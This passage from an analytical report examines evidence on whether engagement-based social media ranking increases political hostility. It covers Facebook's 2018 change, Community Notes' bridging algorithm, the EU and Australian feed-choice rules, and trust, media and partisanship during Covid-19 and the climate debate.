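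In a 2019 internal report, Facebook staff passed on complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Some of the parties that had become more negative worried about the effect on democracy.

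Facebook denied that a ranking change had divided the public. A spokesperson pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, an engineering executive, said people would find ways to exploit any such formula and that a team was working to limit the damage. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook weakened part of the formula for political and health content in 2020, but Mark Zuckerberg resisted extending the change if it would noticeably reduce interaction.

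The spokesperson is right about long-term trends, but that doesn't address the parties' complaint, which was about their own posts after 2018. The complaint is unusually direct evidence because it comes from the people who decided what to post. But the Polish figure is one team's estimate, and a party that chooses to attack its rivals has a motive to blame an algorithm. Researchers could test the complaint by comparing the tone of the same parties' posts on Facebook and Twitter before and after January 2018. A shift that appeared only on Facebook would be hard to attribute to national politics.

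*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that posts by local Republican parties in the United States gained engagement relative to those by local Democratic parties after the change. This suggests that the rewards for posting shifted, but it isn't evidence that either side changed what it posted.

In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio modeled how users' behavior and an algorithm's rankings affect each other. In their model, giving more weight to likes or reshares amplifies misinformation. They also report survey evidence from Italy and the United States that Facebook's 2018 ranking change may have increased ideological extremism and affective polarization. Because the change reached everyone, such surveys can capture effects on content supply that an experiment would miss. But they also capture the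 effects of everything else that happened in those years, including an Italian general election two months after the change was announced.

### What posters learn from likes

The clearest evidence that individuals learn from feedback comes from Twitter. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, trained software to recognize moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users tended to express more outrage the day after their outraged tweets drew more likes and shares than usual.

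The effect was small. For someone who usually got five likes and shares per tweet and received ten for an outraged one, the model predicted 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. The study does not show that these increases accumulate. If they did, without fading, 28 days of 2.5% increases would double the outrage a person expressed (1.025²⁸ ≈ 2). Politicians may learn faster because one successful attack can bring them many times their usual response.

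Two experiments with 240 people on a simulated platform support the view that likes cause people to express more outrage. Participants chose between outraged and neutral posts, and those who received more likes for outrage learned to choose it more often. On Twitter, users in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage but responded less to feedback. They may have been following their group's norms. If so, a new ranking formula would change their posts slowly, if at all.

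These findings don't isolate the effect of ranking. Readers would also have liked some of the posts in a chronological feed. Ranking probably strengthens the lesson by showing an outraged post to more people who will like it, but the study had no comparison group of posters whose audiences all used chronological feeds. The tweets concerned controversies from 2017 and 2018, after Twitter had introduced ranking.

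### Meta's retreat from politics

Meta has since twice changed how it treats political posts for nearly all users. In February 2021 it began testing ways to show less political content on Facebook, and later gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking such posts. In February 2024, Instagram and Threads, Meta's rival to X, stopped recommending political posts from accounts a user did not follow unless the user asked for them. Meta reversed course in January 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, called the earlier approach blunt and said the company would phase political content back in according to each user's interests.

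The best evidence on the reduction again comes from internal documents. In *Facebook Wanted Out of Politics. It Was Messier Than Anyone Expected* (2023), Horwitz, Hagey and Emily Glazer reported that heavily demoting political and social posts reduced views of high-quality news publishers more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell. These results fit the Meta experiment in which people who stopped seeing reshared posts learned less about the news. They also suggest a danger for public debate about catastrophic risks, because a rule that demotes "politics" is likely to demote posts about vaccine policy or emissions, whoever publishes them.

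The reversal is harder to study because Meta announced it together with the end of its US fact-checking program, two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration. A rise in political hostility in early 2025 would therefore have at least three possible causes. Bagchi and colleagues faced a similar problem in studying Meta's emergency measures of 2020, which began amid a disputed election.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

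Bridging-based ranking rewards posters differently, because they must win over more than one camp. The largest working example is X's Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections or explanations to go under misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which ones everyone sees. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), titled after the program's original name.

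Volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm then models each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = baseline + user term + note term + (user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline is the same for everyone. The user term is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The product at the end is positive when the user and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The algorithm infers these viewpoints by finding the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing.

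Only the note term counts toward display, and in the main model it has to reach about 0.40. The fitting procedure penalizes large values five times as heavily in the baseline, user and note terms as in the viewpoint terms. So when shared politics can explain why people liked a note, the model attributes their ratings to politics and the note term stays low.

The table compares two notes, using invented numbers and ignoring the penalty. The baseline is 0.2 and every user term is 0. There are 90 left-leaning raters with a viewpoint of +1 and 10 right-leaning raters with a viewpoint of −1.

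| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the left | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average rating from the right | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Note's viewpoint | +0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Displayed | No | Yes |

A simple vote would favor note A. In the model, however, A's viewpoint accounts for both its popularity on the left (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0) and its failure on the right (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0), so only note B appears.

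Agreement between camps is still not the same as truth. If the two sides disagree about whether a vaccine is safe, an accurate note about its safety may get the same ratings as note A and never appear. As a result, notes may be scarcest on the subjects where a divided public most needs them.

### Speed, coverage and spread

Notes work well once they appear, but most arrive late. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. They estimated what would have happened without a note by combining similar posts that never received one. After a note appeared, a post drew 46% fewer reposts and 14% fewer views than estimated. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11% and 6%. The repost figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the reposts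 expected without a note had already happened when the note appeared (11 ÷ 46 ≈ 0.24, leaving 0.76).

Other users often spot the problem much sooner. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) covers 2.2 million comments on 1,841 misleading posts. On 99.4% of these posts, someone had written a fact-checking comment before anyone created the official note. Much of the delay therefore comes after a reader has pointed out the problem, while someone writes a note and people with different viewpoints rate it. A platform could use early comments to request notes sooner, though some comments that look like corrections will be wrong.

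Coverage is also poor. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes never reached the public. Many of those notes may not have deserved publication, so the share of misleading posts without a visible note is a better measure of coverage. In *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that has often criticized X, found that 209 of 283 misleading posts about the US election did not show an accurate note to all users. If notes appear on the other 26% and reduce their reposts by 11%, total reposts of such posts fall by only about 3%. This estimate assumes that all the posts are equally popular, and it relies on a sample that was not random.

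Requiring agreement is meant to stop one side from controlling the notes, but it causes some loss of coverage and lets a determined minority block notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes are vulnerable to rater bias and manipulation*, simulated raters who tried to block particular notes and found that a group making up 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful ones. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) raises a related concern about the influence of a few very active volunteers.

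Notes also test the supply argument. If posters learn what spreads, losing nearly half of a post's later reposts, along with any payment from X for that post, should teach them to be more careful. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no significant overall change in how much users posted, or how much misleading content they posted, after a correction. The quarter of accounts that had been the most misleading posted 8.3% more misleading content. They also published 10.2% more original posts, so the increase seems to reflect more posting rather than lower accuracy per post.

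This counts against the idea that posters adjust quickly to any change in reward. It is weaker evidence against Clementson's argument about gradual change, because a note usually appears after the post has received most of its attention. Someone who gains thousands of reposts and then loses a few hundred may reasonably conclude that the post was a success.

Politicians might write differently if bridging determined which posts spread. Community Notes uses bridging only to select notes, while X ranks the posts themselves with its ordinary formula. The five prosocial rankers reordered posts, but only for the people in the experiment, so they gave politicians no reason to change their posts.

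### Europe's optional feed

Laws can change feeds for a whole country, including the readers that politicians and publishers care about most. Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behavior. The alternative can be a non-chronological feed, such as a list of the most popular videos in a user's country, which could reward outrage as much as a personalized feed does.

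Europe's rule is a weak test because the profiled feed remains the default. The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds* points out that platforms do not have to tell Europeans about the option to switch. Some also made it difficult to leave the profiled feed for good. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users make a lasting choice, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed. People who search for the setting also differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about ranking. And if few people switch, posters have no reason to change what they share.

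### Australia's 2026 law

Australia is going further. Under the plan announced in Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed, either one with personalized recommendations or one with the friends and creators they follow. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) described the plan as a move to chronological defaults, but the announcement does not require the second feed to show the newest posts first. A platform could apparently still rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement.

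Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on November 25, 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that platforms will have to let users turn algorithms off. But the vote alone did not create that option. The September draft let the communications minister require "user empowerment tools" but did not mention the feed choice directly, according to *Digital Duty of Care* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mallesons.

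The final law works the same way, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The minister can now write the feed rules but has not yet done so, and the wider duty of care takes effect after a 12-month transition.

The duty itself may do little about political hostility. Writing for UTS (2026), the law researcher Michael Davis noted that the September draft protected adults only from listed kinds of seriously harmful material and conduct. He thought it unlikely to cover risks to democracy or elections, which are central to the European law. The feed choice is therefore the part of the Australian law most relevant to ranking's effect on public debate.

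It could also become the best available test of the supply argument. Australian politicians write mainly for Australians, so if many of their readers leave the recommended feed, the rewards for their posts will change. Researchers could compare their posts before and after the change with those of politicians in New Zealand, who use the same platforms. If Australian posts became calmer and New Zealand's did not, that would support Clementson. If many Australians left the recommended feed but neither country's posts changed, that would count against the argument, at least over that period.

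The test depends on how many people switch. In September 2026, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. The heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds, 44% to 38%. Stated preferences may not predict behavior. Hutchinson notes that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users say they want a feed without an algorithm but engage less when they get one.

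Heavy users matter more to posters because they see more posts. Suppose everyone with a preference acts on it, and the heaviest fifth of users account for 70% of viewing. About 36% of people would then keep the ranked feed, by YouGov's figures, but they would account for about 47% of viewing. Posters would still have a strong reason to write for the algorithm even if most people had left the ranked feed.

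Researchers will also need data. The Australian Government's September draft of the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* would let the online safety regulator require platforms to report on features that increase the risk of harm. According to Mallesons, it would also let approved researchers obtain platform data and study platforms through accounts opened under false identities. But researchers would have to start collecting posts before the new feed choice takes effect to measure a change in what Australians post.

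## Covid-19 as a test of collective response

Every country faced the same danger from Covid-19 within a few months, so researchers can compare how societies with different levels of trust and division responded. These comparisons offer evidence about the last steps in the causal chain, from attitudes to collective decisions and deaths, which the feed experiments did not test.

### Trust and infections in 177 countries

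In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) estimated infections per person in 177 countries up to September 2021, including infections that official counts missed. They adjusted these rates for conditions that governments can't easily change, such as altitude, season, population density and income. They then compared the adjusted rates with 28 features of each country's politics, society and health system, one at a time. To correct for running 28 tests, they counted an association as significant only if its P value was below 0.0018.

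Infection rates were lower in countries where people trusted the government and one another, and where corruption was less common. Expert ratings of how well countries had prepared for a pandemic did not predict infection rates, and neither did trust in science or whether the head of government had run a populist campaign.

If these relationships are causal, and every country had at least matched Denmark's trust in government, the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections (95% uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%). For trust in other people, the figure is 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). Among richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more people, which is one way trust might have helped.

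But the relationships may not be causal, and Bollyky and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the analysis to identify causes. People trust one another less in countries with more corruption and income inequality, and a corrupt government may handle an epidemic badly whatever its citizens think of it. Testing one feature at a time can't separate these influences. Some of the trust surveys also date from the pandemic itself, when a good response could have raised trust. Even if the two kinds of trust had separate effects, 60.6% of the variation in infection rates would remain unexplained.

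Two smaller studies also found lower Covid-19 mortality where trust was higher. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, compared deaths in mainly advanced countries and found little sign that authoritarian governments did better than trusting societies. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* measured how much people trusted one another using surveys from 2002 to 2018, so the pandemic response can't have influenced the answers. Income inequality could still explain both low trust and high mortality.

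### Party and behavior in the United States

Americans' behavior during the pandemic differed by party. *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics* (2026) reports that Republicans averaged 6.6 contacts a day and Democrats 5.3. Among people who had contacts, 54.8% of Republicans and 65.6% of Democrats wore masks. In May 2021, 57.1% of Republicans and 74.0% of Democrats said they had gone to get a vaccine.

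Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, combined smartphone location data with 13,334 survey responses from April 2020 to February 2021. They found that the gap between the parties persisted to the end of that period, even among people at high risk, although evidence of the danger had accumulated.

These differences probably caused additional deaths. *The health costs of losing political representation* (2025) summarizes earlier research that used location data from 15 million smartphones. In that research, Republican counties practiced less physical distancing and later had higher infection and death rates.

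*The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* shows that in the first three months, the virus mainly hit Democratic-leaning cities with many international connections. Between October 2020 and February 2021, however, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask mandates had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties, even after adjustment for several measures of social vulnerability. Fixed differences between counties can't easily explain this reversal, although the virus also reached rural areas later.

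*The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (2026), a longer study of individual Americans, finds that politics consistently predicted mortality only after 2020. But ideology had already become more predictive of health during the 2010s, so Covid-19 may not be the whole explanation.

A gap between parties does not prove that polarization caused the harm. If one party's leaders tell supporters that a disease is mild, and the supporters believe them, the two parties will behave differently even if their members like each other. Affective polarization does its own damage if people reject good advice because the other side gives it. Lima, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality*, found higher peaks of excess deaths in Brazilian municipalities that voted more heavily for President Jair Bolsonaro, who dismissed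 the danger. Either explanation would fit that result.

Few studies measure polarization itself. A systematic review, *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), found only nine that met its criteria, all from the United States or Europe. All nine were cross-sectional (they compared people or places at one time), so they can't show whether polarization came before the health-related behavior.

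### Divided places that responded well

Some American states did well despite the country's divisions. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* found no significant relationship between a state's death rate and its governor's party. Of the ten states with the lowest adjusted death rates, five had Republican governors. However, states where a larger share of people voted for Donald Trump in 2020 had more infections and deaths. Three of the five Republican-governed states, Vermont, New Hampshire and Maryland, voted for Joe Biden, so their governors may have benefited from cautious voters, but the other two, Ohio and Nebraska, voted for Trump.

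Taiwan is a clearer case. Its two main parties disagree bitterly over relations with China, yet Bollyky and colleagues list it among the places that did well at preventing infections. These examples show that a politically divided society can respond effectively, but they don't rule out that it would have done better with less division.

### Misleading stories and outright falsehoods

To judge whether social media contributed to these differences in behavior, researchers need to know what people saw and how it affected them. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined the two for vaccine stories on Facebook in the first three months of 2021:

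impact per user = sum over all links of (views per user × effect of one view)

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how researchers estimated the second term. In randomized experiments, they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. The more strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health, the more it lowered intentions to get vaccinated, whether or not the headline was true. The researchers used this pattern to predict the effect of each of 13,206 widely viewed links, then multiplied each prediction by the number of views Facebook had recorded for that link.

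Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false received 8.7 million views, according to *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. That is only 0.037 views for each of Facebook's roughly 233 million American users. In the experiments, false claims lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.06 percentage points per user, close to the published estimate of 0.05.

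By contrast, one *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination received 54.9 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. It would have done as much harm as those stories even if each view had only one-sixth the effect of a view of a flagged story. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who scrolled past would have seen only the headline.

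In total, unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged. Sources with low credibility ratings received only 5.1% of views of vaccine stories. Measures aimed at false claims or unreliable publishers would therefore have missed much of the harm.

The estimate of 2.28 points is less certain than the ranking of the two kinds of story. A loss of that size would mean about 5.3 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated. The study's exploratory estimate was that up to 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without this content. Both figures assume that the effects of repeated headlines add up, and that a headline in a busy feed persuades as much as one in a survey. If people stop reacting after the first few stories, the true effect is smaller.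 But the study counted only links, so it left out the effects of comments, photographs and posts without links.

### The influence of cable television

Cable news is a useful comparison because every viewer of a channel sees the same program at the same time, without algorithmic ranking. Channel numbers also create a natural experiment, because casual viewers watch a channel more when its number is low, and the numbers vary between cable systems for reasons that have little to do with local attitudes to disease. If places where Fox News has a low number respond differently to a pandemic, the channel is probably a cause.

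*The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (Simonov, Sacher and colleagues, 2022) studied compliance with stay-at-home advice, using a natural experiment and location data from about 8 million phones. *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Pinna, Picard and Goessmann, 2022) studied vaccination, using channel numbers.

*Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) compared two Fox News shows that aired in consecutive hours, hosted by Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson. The shows were similar, but Carlson warned about the virus from January 2020, while Hannity ignored or downplayed it until early March. In a survey of 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or older, Hannity's viewers changed their behavior four days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's viewers changed theirs three days earlier.

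| Study | Difference in viewing | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simonov and colleagues | 10% more Fox News viewing in a zip code | Compliance with staying at home 0.76 percentage points lower |
| Pinna and colleagues | One more hour of Fox News a week for the average household | 0.35 to 0.76 fewer full vaccinations a week per 100 people in May and June 2021 |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | Hannity's audience larger relative to Carlson's by one standard deviation | 2% more deaths by March 21, 2020, and 9% more by April 11 |

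The death figures come from a comparison between counties that used many statistical controls, but a separate natural experiment based on when people turn on their televisions gave results in the same direction. Comparing these two audiences is especially informative because they watched the same network and had similar politics. Hostility between parties can't easily explain why they behaved differently, so the content of the programs probably mattered. Neither host was always the better guide. Pinna and colleagues note that Carlson later took a strong stance against the vaccines.

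The effect on vaccination is less certain. Pinna and colleagues found it only among people under 65, and it faded by the end of June. *A population level study on the determinants of COVID-19 vaccination rates*, which included more variables, found that the share of people who were unvaccinated had no consistent relationship with cable news viewing and no significant relationship with a measure of misinformation on Twitter. But it covered a longer period, so averaging could have hidden a short-lived effect.

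These results show that a large partisan gap in behavior could have opened without ranked feeds. They don't show that television mattered more than Facebook, because the television studies estimate the effect of extra viewing on real behavior, while Allen, Watts and Rand estimated the effect of all vaccine-skeptical links on intentions. Television clips also circulate on social media, so the two influences overlap.

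### Doctors' videos and early warnings

Facebook could also deliver advice that helped. For *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (2021), Breza, Stanford and colleagues had doctors and nurses record 20-second videos asking people to stay home for Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020. They ran the videos as Facebook advertisements in randomly chosen zip codes across 13 states, covering three-quarters of the zip codes in some counties and one-quarter in others. The campaign reached about 12 million users before Thanksgiving and 23 million before Christmas.

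In the counties with more advertising, the distance people traveled in the three days before each holiday, relative to February 2020, fell by about one percentage point more than in the other counties. In the zip codes that received the videos, infections were 3.5% lower in the two weeks beginning five days after the holiday (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.2%). The effect did not seem to last beyond that. People were no less likely to leave home on the holiday itself, so infections may have fallen because people took fewer long trips, though the researchers could not observe whom people met.

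The campaign worked about equally well in Republican and Democratic counties, which suggests that doctors could still persuade people in a polarized country. But the team dropped 60 very rural, strongly Republican counties before Christmas because some hostile comments made them fear a backlash. The study also doesn't show that ranking helps, because the researchers paid for the videos to appear, while an unpaid video from the same doctor would have had to compete for a place in the feed.

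Social media can also carry a warning before officials act. On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a WeChat group about patients with an illness like SARS. Screenshots spread online, and the police reprimanded Li a few days later. Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until January 20. On December 31, a health official in Taiwan read about the warning on PTT, an online bulletin board, and inspectors began checking passengers from Wuhan that day.

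The warning started in a private group chat, where members could see it without an algorithm first predicting that it would be popular. Engagement-based ranking might spread such a message faster because it is alarming, or bury it because few people understand it at first. It would treat false alarms the same way. Taiwan benefited because someone with the knowledge to judge the post and the authority to act on it happened to see it.

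### How much of the exposure came from ranking

None of these studies isolates the effect of ranking. The *Chicago Tribune* article might have reached tens of millions of people even if feeds had been chronological, since many users followed news pages or had friends who shared it. Li and Gao describe the recommendation algorithm as an unobserved factor in research on how misinformation spreads. Ranking might have had opposite effects on the two kinds of vaccine story. Facebook demoted posts that fact-checkers had flagged, which may be one reason so few people saw them. An alarming but accurate report could draw many comments and be ranked higher as a result.

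The closest evidence comes from an internal Facebook test, which the Los Angeles Times described in *As anti-vaccine comments began proliferating, Facebook froze* (2021). Researchers ranked vaccine posts by trustworthiness instead of engagement for more than 6,000 users in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines. Content with claims that fact-checkers had debunked fell by nearly 12%, and content from authoritative health organizations rose by 8%. Facebook adopted many of the study's suggestions about a month later, and said it had needed time to consider them.

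Based on Allen, Watts and Rand's estimates, a 12% cut in flagged falsehoods would have raised vaccination intentions by only 0.006 percentage points, or about 14,000 people among Facebook's American users. The same cut in misleading stories that weren't flagged would have raised them by 0.27 percentage points, or about 640,000 people. But Facebook's test did not report its effect on those stories, and a rule that favors trustworthy publishers might have ranked the *Chicago Tribune* higher. The test also compared two ranking rules with each other rather than with a chronological feed. A chronological feed could have been worse than either, since it contained more posts from untrustworthy sources in Meta's 2020 experiment.

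Facebook's internal research found that up to 60% of comments on vaccine posts opposed vaccines or expressed reluctance. If comments raise a post's score, objections can make a health agency's advice spread widely, and everyone who sees the advice may also see the objections.

People also found anti-vaccine material outside the feed, which supports the demand theory. Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*, studied about a million posts from public pages and groups. After Facebook began removing vaccine misinformation in late 2020, anti-vaccine pages had 51% fewer posts than earlier trends predicted, and groups had 63% fewer. Yet engagement with the pages repeatedly returned to its predicted level, and engagement in the groups averaged 52% above theirs. The people who ran the pages linked to each other's pages,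 so followers could find new ones when Facebook deleted old ones.

Ranking may also have contributed. Facebook reportedly gave more weight to likes, love and sadness than to anger, because it considered angry reactions a sign of harmful content. The share of favored reactions to anti-vaccine posts then rose by 30% on pages and 33% in groups. Stories about alleged vaccine deaths drew many "sad" reactions, so a rule meant to reduce harmful content may have promoted them. But Broniatowski and colleagues inferred this from the reactions and did not observe anyone's feed. The vaccine rollout also began at about the same time and would have raised interest in side effects anyway. Posts about severe side effects more than quadrupled on anti-vaccine pages, but this increase was only 16% greater than the increase in similar posts on pro-vaccine pages.

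Twitter also had trouble moderating Covid-19 content. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) found that the share of tweets in its sample from vaccine-skeptical communities rose from about 25% before the company's new rules to about 60% by the end of 2022. Some of that rise may have happened because other users lost interest in vaccines.

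Twitter could have measured the effect of ranking, because in 2020 it still had its control group with chronological feeds. Comparing the Covid-19 posts that this group and other users saw would have shown whether ranking increased exposure to false or frightening claims, and a survey of both groups could have shown whether their behavior differed. The pandemic provides good evidence that media content can change behavior in an emergency, and weaker evidence that distrust and partisan division increased deaths. But without a comparison between the two groups, we cannot tell whether people would have behaved differently with chronological feeds.

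## Climate change and AI as subjects of public debate

Covid-19 had everyone's attention within weeks. Climate change builds over decades, and the worst harms people fear from AI have no precedent, so a society could fail to deal with either because too few people keep thinking about it. Feed ranking could affect attention as well as belief by influencing which subjects people see, how long those subjects stay in view and whose posts about them spread.

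### The climate debate on Twitter

Falkenberg, Galeazzi and colleagues (2021), in *Growing polarisation around climate change on social media*, studied English-language retweets about seven UN climate summits, from COP20 (the 20th Conference of the Parties) in 2014 to COP26 in 2021. They inferred users' views from retweets of the 300 or so most retweeted accounts for each summit, placing users who retweeted the same accounts close together on a scale. One cluster of users meant low polarization, and two separate clusters meant high polarization.

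By this measure, polarization stayed low through COP25 in 2019, then rose sharply at COP26. Only three of the most retweeted accounts at COP21, which produced the Paris Agreement, belonged to the minority skeptical of climate action, compared with 56 at COP26. Just six of those 56 focused on climate. The others included news outlets, politicians and campaigners against Covid-19 restrictions.

Few people seem to have changed sides. Prominent accounts that were active during both summits stayed in the same camp, but the skeptical ones attracted a much larger share of retweets in 2021. Falkenberg and colleagues think that people who were already skeptical probably began to express their views more. That could still affect decisions, because politicians and journalists use Twitter heavily and might conclude that skepticism has become more common.

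An earlier study, *Polarizing Tweets on Climate Change* (Tyagi, Babcock and colleagues, 2020), found that people who accepted human-caused climate change and people who doubted it already talked mostly among themselves during COP24 in 2018. The low figures before 2019 don't necessarily conflict with this finding, because the two studies measured different things. A few skeptics who talk only to each other are highly segregated, but they barely change the overall distribution of users.

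The timing does not suggest that ranking alone caused the split. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and polarization stayed low at the next four summits. Falkenberg and colleagues found that skeptical activity started to grow in 2019, around the time of the global climate strikes and the Australian bushfires, and suggest that the growth was partly a backlash against activists. Ranking may have added to the growth once it began. Twitter's own audit found that its ranking favored the main right-wing party in most of the countries studied, and right-wing politicians were prominent among the skeptics at COP26. People mostly retweet what they see, so the retweet data reflect both ranking and users' own choices.

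Falkenberg and colleagues also looked for tweets that people retweeted across the divide, and found many accusations of hypocrisy, for example about politicians who travel by private jet. Bridging-based ranking, which rewards approval from both camps, might therefore spread cynicism about climate leaders. Some of that cynicism would be warranted, but it would not help the two sides agree on a policy.

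### A division older than ranked feeds

American politicians resisted climate policy long before social media feeds existed. In 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or set no limits for developing countries. Both parties agreed on that vote, so polarization cannot explain the result.

Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap documented growing polarization between Republicans and Democrats over global warming from 2001 to 2010. For most of that decade, few people got their news from a ranked feed. In a 2021 study of party cues in the news, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula link Republican skepticism to a backlash against Democratic leaders who spoke up for climate action. On that account, ordinary news coverage could divide the public just by showing which party cared about the subject.

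Politicians also led the debate online. The Daily Climate's *Social media fuels climate misinformation* reports research that found Donald Trump and conservative media outlets were leading promoters of climate denial on Twitter between 2017 and 2019. A president's posts would also reach millions of people in a chronological feed.

Ranking therefore did not start the American division over climate change, but it could still have widened it or kept it going.

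### Climate posts in ranked feeds

An audit could test whether ranked feeds contain more climate falsehoods than chronological ones. EU DisinfoLab (2025), a disinformation research group, described recommender systems as "unexamined vectors" for spreading such falsehoods. It also found that none of the platforms it assessed had included climate in the systemic risk audits that European law requires. According to the full factsheet (Heinrich Böll Foundation, 2025), TikTok was the only one of these platforms with a moderation policy specifically for climate.

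The platforms' changes are hard to evaluate for the same reason. In 2019, YouTube reduced recommendations of "borderline" videos and reported that Americans spent 70% less time watching them through recommendations. But Fadi Quran of the campaign group Avaaz told Time that it was unclear whether the policy covered climate denial.

In its research on weather disasters, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate studied 100 viral posts on each of three platforms. The Social Science Research Council's summary of the findings reports that the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's false claims about the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 drew more views on X than posts by the federal emergency agency, the *Los Angeles Times* and ten other news outlets and emergency agencies combined. On X, 88% of the misleading posts came from verified accounts, according to The Star's *Extreme weather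 misinformation 'putting lives at risk,' study warns* (2025).

These figures show that falsehoods can overwhelm official advice during an emergency, but not how much ranking contributed. Jones already had a large following, and view counts include views that came through reposts or links. The share of verified accounts is hard to interpret without knowing how many accurate viral posts also came from them.

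General audits provide indirect evidence. Morosini and colleagues found that X's ranked feed contained more right-leaning posts than its chronological one, and climate skepticism on the platform comes mostly from the right. Skeptical climate posts plausibly gain too, but they may draw fewer replies than posts about immigration or political scandals, in which case ranking could push all climate posts lower in the feed.

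### Whether ranking shortens attention

Public attention now moves between subjects faster than it used to. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, recorded the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter in every hour of the year. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013, but only 11.9 hours in 2016. Popular hashtags reached roughly the same peaks in both years, but they rose and fell more steeply in 2016.

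To explain this, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues modeled topics that compete for a limited supply of attention. In simplified form:

growth of a topic = production rate × current popularity × (1 − boredom − competition)

A topic grows at first because people copy each other. People get more bored with it the more they have recently consumed about it, and it faces more competition when other topics are more popular. When people both produce and consume content faster, a topic takes off sooner and they tire of it sooner. In the simplest case, with one topic and no forgetting, doubling both rates makes the topic rise and fall twice as fast but leaves its peak unchanged, so it receives half as much attention in total.

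Changing that one speed was enough to reproduce the trends in the data. The explanation is also realistic, since tweets containing top hashtags rose from two million a week in late 2013 to four million by the end of 2016.

Ranking is unlikely to be the main cause. Twitter had a chronological feed for most of this period, and the fall was gradual. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also found that turnover sped up in a century of books and four decades of film ticket sales, which no feed algorithm ranked. However, they did not test ranking itself, and it could speed up turnover indirectly. People in the Meta experiment spent more time on the platforms when they had ranked feeds, and so probably read more.

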